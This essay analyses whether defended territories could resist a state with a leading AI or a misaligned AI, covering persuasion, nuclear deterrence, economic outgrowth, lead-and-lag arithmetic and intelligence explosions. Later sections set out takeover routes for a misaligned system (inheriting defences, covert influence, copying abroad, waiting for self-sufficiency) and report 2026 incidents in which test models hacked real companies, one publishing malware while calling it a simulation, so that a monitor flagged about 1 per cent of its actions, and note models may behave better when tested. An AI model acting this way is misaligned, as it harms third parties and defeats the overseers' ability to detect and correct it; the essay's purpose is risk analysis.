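Most of a country runs on systems that are harder to update than software like curl. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that power stations and waterworks may go years or decades without updates, because the equipment cannot stop running, the supplier has gone out of business, or newer software would not work with the rest. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from RUSI, reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI against known weaknesses in such old equipment, at scale, by 2028. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames the problem on years of buying "tech on the cheap". A defended territory needs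 both its phones and its power grid to be secure, but new phones may therefore reach the secure end state much sooner than the grid.

### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade a government not to defend itself does not have to defeat its defences. In the scenario, corporate and political leaders trust the leading system and see no reason to prepare against it. Persuasion falls under the second half of the definition because the others come to want what the attacker wants.

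Buterin offers two remedies. The first is a more fragmented supply of information, which he thinks is already developing as people leave Twitter for various other places. The second is a personal AI that runs on its owner's device, is loyal to its owner, and warns of manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with a slightly less superintelligent adviser. Buterin admits that giving everyone such an adviser within a few years is unrealistic, but it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisive choices.

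Kokotajlo asked who would build the adviser. In the scenario, no rival company has a trustworthy system that is nearly as capable as the leader's. The Chinese competitor's AI comes close, but the competitor has raced just as hard and its AI is misaligned too. American leaders would not trust a Chinese adviser anyway, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This is only one example, but it counts against the hope that defensive AI always arrives in time.

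Neither side had measurements, and persuasion has the weakest evidence of the three routes they discussed. Buterin's remedy, like his answer on hacking, requires the defender to have an AI that is close to the attacker's in ability and that the defender can trust.

### Three conditions for the defences to hold

Buterin sets out three conditions on which his countermeasures depend:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
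- The leading AI cannot hack every other country's or city's defences and switch them off at once.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to make the effort of defending themselves.

He regards the first as an open question. Some police forces are under tight national command and others are local, and governments could buy everything from one large contractor or mix local and open-source technology. His arguments about hacking and persuasion are meant to show that the other two are achievable.

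Kokotajlo agreed that meeting the conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, but he did not agree that it could prevent defeat. Even if France had a power grid and a communications network that no superintelligence could hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones from factories in both the United States and China, by far the two largest economies and in the middle of an industrial explosion. Kokotajlo expected real events to be messier than the scenario but still grim for humanity. Lukas Finnveden, who joined the discussion, doubted that AI-equipped local police could resist AI-equipped national forces even inside the United States.

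France's problem is resources. Its defences may work perfectly against every kind of attack their builders planned for and still fail if there are too many attacks. The discussion of economic growth below returns to this danger.

In the discussion, the commenter abramdemski pointed out that the best AI systems in the scenario belong to one coalition and would themselves have to invent the filters, sensors and secure software. They could simply do it badly. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, proposed asking the AI and human experts each to list the 50 most promising defensive projects, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo thought this check would fail. He compared it to the reforms that outsiders can already say OpenAI ought to make to prevent a concentration of power. The company has not made most of them, and people disagree about whether that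 is sinister or merely different from what the critics would like. An AI could likewise fund plenty of showy defensive work and neglect the few projects that would stop it.

Kokotajlo and Buterin are closer on the central point than their argument suggests. Kokotajlo granted that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular strategy, including bioweapons, but feared that a rival only six months behind would still lose. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else roughly keeps up. A secret programme in a well-defended territory is one way an actor could get that far ahead. Buterin therefore rejects the claim that a home-built system would inevitably defeat everyone else's defences, but he doesn't show that those defences would hold against whatever anyone builds.

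### The nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons protect their owners by raising C. An attacker may be able to win the war, but enough of the defender's missiles would survive, mostly in submarines, to make winning pointless. A new AI system could remove this protection by helping its owner find the submarines or shoot down their missiles.

The attacker needs to be almost perfect at sinking each submarine to have a good chance of sinking them all. Suppose a country has 12 missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all 12 is only 28 per cent. If the chance for each rises to 99 per cent, the chance of sinking all of them reaches 89 per cent. A breakthrough in detection would probably work against the whole fleet at once, so the fleet could quickly go from safe to unsafe.

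Garfinkel and Dafoe examined a ship that defends itself against missiles with interceptors. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and the ship fires the same number at every missile, the share of missiles that get through is (1 − P) raised to that number. With P at 90 per cent and two interceptors per missile, one missile in a hundred gets through. A salvo of 100 then delivers one on average, and a salvo of 1,000 delivers ten, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. Unlike in the border and software cases, growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender cannot deploy enough interceptors to leave no gaps.

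This result supports deterrence, because deterrence depends on the retaliating country's missiles getting through. An aggressor cannot neutralise a growing arsenal just by building interceptors in proportion. It would need much better ones. If each interceptor had a 99 per cent chance of stopping a missile, firing two at each would let through one missile in ten thousand. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s tried to make nuclear missiles obsolete and failed. That failure is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but the engineers did not have superhuman AI to help them.

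The deterrent may also fail without a war. A government that suspects its submarines can be detected has to decide, in the next crisis, whether to rely on them for the country's survival. If it backs down, its rival has overturned the strategic balance without an attack, and may not even have been able to detect the submarines.

### Outgrowing everyone else

The last route is economic and needs no weapons or threats. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether the country that leads in AI could become so productive that other countries' economies hardly matter. Forethought describes its conclusions as speculative and does not address whether other countries would intervene by force.

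In recent history, economies have doubled about every 30 years. If the United States and Britain grow at the same steady rate, the US economy stays eight times as large as Britain's. Forethought expects steady growth to end once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth speeds up. Most economists do not expect such an acceleration. In Forethought's simple model, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

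Suppose a leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, has 40. Under that formula their paths diverge as follows:

| Leader's growth so far | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Twofold | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Tenfold | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Hundredfold | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Nobody in the table becomes poorer, but the rest of the world ends up with about a fiftieth of the leader's output even after almost tripling its own. A defence that costs a tenth as much as the attack it stops protects a country against an attacker with up to ten times its output, but not against one with fifty times. The leader may never need to attack if it can set its own terms.

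A country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow all the others, because the others can trade with each other. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought considers it plausible that a lead in AI would raise this to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from one third to eight thirds, giving the United States 73 per cent of the total. One precedent is weak support for such an estimate. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could begin to outgrow the rest without first raising their share.

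No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. In Forethought's illustration, a sudden break temporarily reduces everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of total output would still be ahead afterwards, and if its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. It could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get favourable terms.

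Forethought takes more seriously another objection, that followers can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. To stay ahead, a leader would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and prevent foreigners from taking its robots apart. But American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so the companies would profit from having their AI direct workers in German factories, for example, and the new machines would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely come from an alliance that extends today's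 export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states, though a small group that seized power at home might also try.

Such a lead might fade once the leader ran out of things to invent and the others caught up, but claiming resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with a temporary advantage could claim much of the rest. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources, but even a proportional share would make the imbalance last.

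Hardening makes this route easier in one respect, because a country's strong defences would prevent others from stopping it by force. They might want to do so if they saw it pulling ahead, a possibility that Forethought set aside. They could still refuse to trade with it, but that works only while it needs what they sell.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it, and finds this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then have to grow perhaps $1 trillion of machines and factories to more than the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns before a competitor caught up. If it had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI, although a later note calls faster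 growth more plausible if AI has already improved itself rapidly by then. Unlike a foreign rival, the company would also have a government that could enter its factories, because they would be on that government's territory.

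## How large a lead would be needed, and whether defenders could keep up

Buterin concedes that defence fails when one actor gets very far ahead. Whether a lead is large enough for that depends on three quantities. The lead itself is how far one actor's best system is ahead of the next actor's, measured in time. The adaptation lag is how long it takes to put defences in place after a new attack becomes possible. The growth rate, given here as a doubling time, determines how much stronger an attacker becomes over those periods.

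### What a delay costs

Suppose defenders learn of every new attack as soon as it becomes possible, but their defences take one adaptation lag to catch up with it. The attacker's capability is then 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times what current defences can match. With a 12-month lag, that is about 3.3 times if capability doubles every 7 months (1.7 doublings), and about 10 times if it doubles every 3.6 months (3.3 doublings).

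A secret programme is harder to defend against, because its neighbours can't prepare for attacks they don't know about. If they don't learn what is possible until they build a comparable system themselves, the programme's lead has to be added to the lag. The last column of the table below adds a lead of six months, the lower end of David Sacks's estimate of the American lead over China.

| Doubling time | Gap with a 12-month lag | Gap with a 12-month lag and a 6-month lead |
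|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 32-fold |

Whether such a gap matters depends on how much easier it is to defend than to attack. Suppose defenders can withstand an attacker ten times as capable as the one they prepared for. If capability doubles every 7 months, they can tolerate a combined lead and lag of 23 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they can tolerate only 12, so a one-year lag uses up their whole margin even when nobody has a lead.

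A leader with no plans to attack can narrow the gap by letting defenders use a new system first, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a three-month head start reduces the gap from 10-fold to 5.7-fold.

These two doubling times describe growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, and nobody knows how to convert that into attack power. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at hacking a power grid. The 10-fold gap in task length would be about a 3-fold gap in attack power if attack power grew as the square root of task length, and a 100-fold gap if it grew as the square.

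### Steady growth, accelerating growth and sudden jumps

When leader and follower both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If both double in capability every six months and the leader is six months ahead, its system is twice as capable today and will still be twice as capable in ten years. If the leader grows faster, the ratio increases. A leader that doubles every 3.6 months triples its advantage each year over a follower that doubles every 7 months.

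If growth is faster than exponential, even a follower on exactly the same path falls further behind. On the kind of curve that Forethought used for economic growth, capability would be inversely proportional to the time left before the formula reaches infinity. Two years before that point, a leader with a six-month lead would be 1.25 times as capable as the follower. The leader would be twice as capable six months before it, and seven times as capable one month before it. Real growth would hit a limit before the formula reached infinity, but the leader could be far ahead by then.

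A single jump can also be enough. Suppose a leader that is normally twice as capable as its follower discovers a training method that makes its systems five times better, and the follower needs six months to discover the same method. The leader is ten times as capable as the follower for those six months and twice as capable afterwards. If the follower's defences can withstand an eightfold gap, attacking is worthwhile only during those six months, but the follower's later recovery doesn't help if the leader has already attacked.

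### How fast task lengths are growing

The 7-month and 3.6-month figures come from work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, or 7 months, but the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

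The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. METR's human testers did not finish every task, and few people attempted some of them, so the human completion times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

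Still, successive doublings of the time horizon are not necessarily equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may have been easy to achieve for this reason.

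Models also do worse when a computer can't check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a promising research direction is closer to these tasks than to coding, which matters for any prediction that AI will soon run AI research alone.

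Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The lag model uses only the doubling time, so this gap doesn't by itself affect it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which affects the model because slower growth means a longer doubling time. The comparison provides little information about Anthropic, which has not published equivalent data.

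### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

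The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

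METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

The public can't check the most important part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

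The gap between what insiders and outsiders know had already appeared in August. Anthropic's published risk report said AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two, while a confidential version that METR read said it was plausible that research had more than doubled in speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had invited METR in, whereas a neighbour trying to judge the pace of a closed military programme would have far less information.

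Anthropic's acceleration may have a less alarming explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps the same improvement in training reached Anthropic later, in which case each company has had a single speed-up rather than a compounding one. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause now are redacted.

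By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported that AI was automating some parts of Google DeepMind's research but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

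On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it need not mean that AI does the research alone. The situation may also have changed in two months. The October finding is still the better guide to Google's pace at that time, because a measurement is stronger evidence than an interview.

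### Why followers might keep up

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most general argument for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest, people can use each 1 per cent of their share to copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. They should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

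Christiano also listed exceptions. People may be unable to build AI that pursues their aims as competently as the misaligned system pursues its own. A persuasive AI can change what people want more easily than they can change what it wants. People are also fragile, so a destructive conflict may kill them and leave the AI running. Persuasion and disease, two of the ways a home-built system could defeat foreign defences, rely on the second and third exceptions respectively.

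The argument also concerns shares of resources, not time. It applies to followers whose technology is about as good as the leader's, so those who are behind need a way to catch up. They have been able to learn methods from published research or by hiring researchers who know them, train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and download the weights of open models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* also describes how, as methods improve, any given capability needs less compute, so more actors can reach it. The same improvements help the actors with the most compute reach new capabilities first.

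A large company that falls behind can recover quickly, as Google did after trailing Anthropic and OpenAI, a gap reported in The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google's previous model above the smaller Flash class scored 30 on a combined index of AI intelligence. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new one 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Few followers have Google's money and chips, however, and all these companies can study one another's products. If a state keeps its programme secret, its rivals have no model to distil and no published methods to copy, so they have to steal the ideas or discover them independently.

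Limited compute may slow even a secret leader. AI can propose experiments faster than people can, but the experiments still have to run on chips. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, used a simple economic model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to show how much this matters. In the model, overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. If research labour and experimental compute also matter equally to software progress, adding labour alone speeds it up only by the square root of the increase, so tripling software progress takes nine times the labour.

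Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes four to nine times the labour, or perhaps ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. On these figures, AI may already be helping researchers enormously, but a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. If the 1.4-fold increase in pace that METR found across all developers is closer to the truth, the same calculation requires only about three times the labour.

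Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argue that a lead in developing AI matters less than a lead in using it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing new methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. On this view, a country with a much better model would still need years to change its economy and its army, and others could use those years to catch up. Kapoor was not surprised when METR reported in November 2026 that models were weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the more creative tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

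Their argument is strongest against an economic or military takeover that depends on millions of new machines. It is weaker against hacking, because an attacker can use a new model without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Slow adoption holds back the leader's economy, but it also hurts defenders by lengthening everyone's adaptation lag. A hospital that takes years to adopt new software also takes years to adopt new security software.

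### Why a lead might run away

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI systems. If it is driven by software, AI finds better algorithms and training methods that let the same chips do more research, which leads to further improvements. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, noted that in some economic models, many years of progress take place within months.

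Whether this feedback speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research the AI systems can do, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one.

- **If r is 1.2,** the next doubling needs 1.78 times the work from twice the labour, so it takes 11 per cent less time. After six doublings, progress is twice as fast as at the start.
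- **If r is 1,** the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential.
- **If r is 0.8,** the next doubling needs 2.38 times the work and takes 19 per cent longer. Progress slows down.

A small change in the estimate of r can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. The calculation also assumes that extra AI labour is fully useful without extra chips for experiments. If experiments become the bottleneck, the effective r is lower.

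In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes gains from compute, although the explosion would match it through software alone. The estimates apply only once AI can do all AI research, and they rest on judgements about inputs that nobody has measured well.

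Even the smaller explosion, with three years of progress in one year, would be hard on defenders. If task lengths double every 7 months, three years of progress is a 35-fold increase, so defenders with a 12-month lag would face a 35-fold gap instead of a 3.3-fold one. Ten years of progress in one year would give a gap of more than 100,000-fold, which is far too large for a model based on task lengths to mean much.

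METR's findings made Davidson more confident that full automation of AI research is coming soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and he considers one far from inevitable. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger, but his view of the second has changed less. Progress at Anthropic has doubled without hitting a compute bottleneck, which refutes the strictest theories of such bottlenecks, but one could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips might never find them.

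Neighbours might not notice a software explosion in time, because it needs no new factories or customers, and companies already keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. A state with a stockpile of chips could advance even faster if an agreement limiting their use broke down.

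However, a developer that keeps its work secret by selling nothing gives up the revenue that its competitors use to buy compute. Leading AI companies other than Google increased their revenue 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and were growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A developer without sales must find another source of money, probably a government.

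### When each side is right

Defenders can keep up with accelerating AI if they adapt faster too. When the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, a 12-month adaptation lag has to fall to about 6 months to hold the gap at 3.3-fold. AI that writes and tests repairs might shorten the lag that much for phones and web servers, but this is much less likely for power stations and waterworks.

Christiano's argument holds when followers have trustworthy AI of their own and control most of the world's resources, and when new methods reach them before the leader can exploit its advantage. Compute bottlenecks make these conditions easier to meet by keeping growth close to exponential, so a lead of a few months stays modest. Google's recovery and its steady internal index are consistent with this.

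The pessimists are right if one developer can keep accelerating on the chips it already has, without its methods leaking out. Anthropic's acceleration could be the start of such a process, or it could be a single improvement that its competitors already had. The pessimists would also be right if a single jump were large enough to exceed the defenders' margin, even if the acceleration didn't continue.

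In either case the leader must turn its better model into a successful attack before the others catch up. If that requires an army of robots, even a one-year lead may be too short, because the leader would first have to build the factories. A lead of a few weeks could be enough if the model can disable the others' defences through their software.

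## When the system is misaligned and takes over its own territory first

All these comparisons of leads and lags assume that the state that built the system still controls it. A misaligned system escaping its makers' control is a different case, though people often confuse the two because both can end with a very capable system threatening everybody. An escaped system starts inside its own country's defences, often with passwords and machines its developers gave it, while a state that attacks its neighbours has to get through their defences from outside.

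Missile shields, navies and border checks are built to stop outside threats, so they do nothing against a misaligned system inside the territory. Other kinds of hardening, such as air filters and secure software, also work against attackers at home, but a system doesn't have to hack a power station it already runs. A country needs internal barriers against its own AI, such as grid operators, police forces and army units that don't all depend on the same system. This is close to Buterin's condition that independent local authorities run physical security.

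### Inherited defences

Whoever controls a hardened territory also controls its defences, factories and weapons. If a misaligned system takes over, it can use the defences built for the population to protect itself from outsiders.

Suppose the neighbours would gain 1,000 by stopping the system, but would lose 200 by trying, whether or not they succeeded. If the territory is poorly defended and they have an even chance of success, their expected gain is 500, more than the loss, so they should intervene. If hardening has cut their chance to 10 per cent, their expected gain is 100, less than the loss, so they should stay out. They would then have a reason to act only once the danger had grown enough that stopping the system would gain them more than 2,000. By then the system would have had more time to prepare, so their chance of success would probably be lower.

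The system may not inherit all of the country's forces, because people still operate most weapons. A system that controls the defence ministry's computers does not automatically command submarine crews, who may notice that something is wrong with an order or refuse to follow it. The more a country automates its forces, the more of them the system inherits.

Separate defended territories also have an advantage over a world with one dominant AI. Vitalik Buterin objected to building a single well-behaved AI hegemon because it would leave everyone else without countermeasures if the hegemon turned out to be misaligned. He also expected political pressure to tie such a hegemon closely to the military, which would make it harder to align. If one of twenty well-defended countries loses control of its AI, the other nineteen still have their own defences against it, although the first country's hardening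 also protects the AI from them.

### Three kinds of takeover

If a system running a country's drones and power stations locks the country's officials out and announces that it is in charge, outsiders will know at once what has happened. Ministers who have escaped abroad can invite foreign forces in, and neighbours can stop selling the territory chips, fuel and spare parts. A blockade could work well if the system still needs imports and human workers, but badly if it has robots and its own chip factories. An open seizure is therefore most dangerous in a large, self-sufficient country with automated forces, and a capable system would have good reason to wait until it was in such a country.

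A system may not need to seize anything if officials already follow its advice. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the company and the government are convinced by late 2027 that the leading AI is safe, and they give it more and more to run. Outsiders would see no coup, only a growing number of data centres and weapons factories, which they would also see in a country that was using AI well. If neighbours attacked, the lawful government would order its forces to defend the system, and most of the population would probably support that decision. Hardening does the most harm in this example because the people inside the territory willingly maintain the defences.

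In the discussion under Kokotajlo's reprint of Buterin's essay, Finnveden suggested giving different military units AI from different companies. Kokotajlo agreed that a country could protect itself this way but expected it not to, because this would slow the race with China and leaders would see no need. Another participant, elifland, thought the most important question was whether people could learn to tell if an AI is aligned. The system would have to stop them from learning this to stay in power.

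Hardening is most useful if the system copies itself abroad. The copies must break into foreign computers, which secure software makes harder, and each government has the authority to switch off machines on its own soil. But copies can survive in a single badly defended country. If each of 50 countries has an independent 95 per cent chance of removing every copy, the chance that all of them succeed is only 8 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 61 per cent. A few surviving copies on stolen computers may not be very dangerous, since frontier models need a lot of computing power. The original has plenty in its home data centre, and removing the copies abroad doesn't affect it.

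### The incidents of 2026

No AI system has taken over a country, but in 2026 models from four companies broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI was the first to disclose a case, reporting on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models then attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test, according to Fortune (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, but says an OpenAI agent got onto the internet by itself through a previously unknown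 flaw.

Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the firm Irregular had run the Google test and was also involved in the incidents at the other three companies. The four failures are therefore not independent, because the same contractor's testing arrangements were involved in all of them.

Anthropic published the most detailed account in September, after finding a fourth incident. In each case, the evaluators set a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it worked out that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic re-ran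 the exercise from various points, the model usually carried on.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly.

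All four models kept to the task they had been given, and none worked with other agents or hid evidence. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards it puts in its released models. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a model would try to seize a country. A separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute is a little more worrying, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

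The incidents are better evidence about whether a developer would notice a loss of control. Anthropic did not find the earliest of its four, which took place in January, until August, although the model had done nothing to conceal it. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 records, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Officials who rely on a system's own explanations could be misled in much the same way. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

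Later models also behaved better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The drop between models still suggests that training can reduce the problem, at least in models that are not trying to hide it.

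### Self-interest as a brake

No government wants its own AI to overthrow it, which gives each a strong reason to restrain itself even without a treaty. A ruler might gain from a system that defeats the neighbours, but not from losing control of it. Dictators already go to great lengths to prevent coups, and they may take this danger at least as seriously as elected leaders do. But self-interest restrains only governments that recognise the danger, which is difficult to do.

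Even a company that worries about misalignment more than most can release the worse-aligned of two models if its tests can't show how much worse it is. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. By its own account, it trained one version on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by accepting failure when a task was impossible. It trained the other without those tasks and penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the boundary tasks a mistake.

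Passing such tests is only limited evidence that a system is aligned. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new system is misaligned, and its tests catch half of misaligned systems and never fail an aligned one. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to 11 per cent. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise tests and behave better during them, which would make a pass even weaker evidence of alignment.

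Governments already disagree widely about the risk (Trump called the warnings a hoax), and the system gets built if even one of them goes ahead. Suppose the danger is large enough that every government would stop if it understood it, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating it. If only one government can build the system, the chance that it gets built is 10 per cent, and if ten can, it is 65 per cent. Real governments read much of the same research, so their mistakes are not independent. That makes it less likely that only one government misjudges the danger, but more likely that all of them do.

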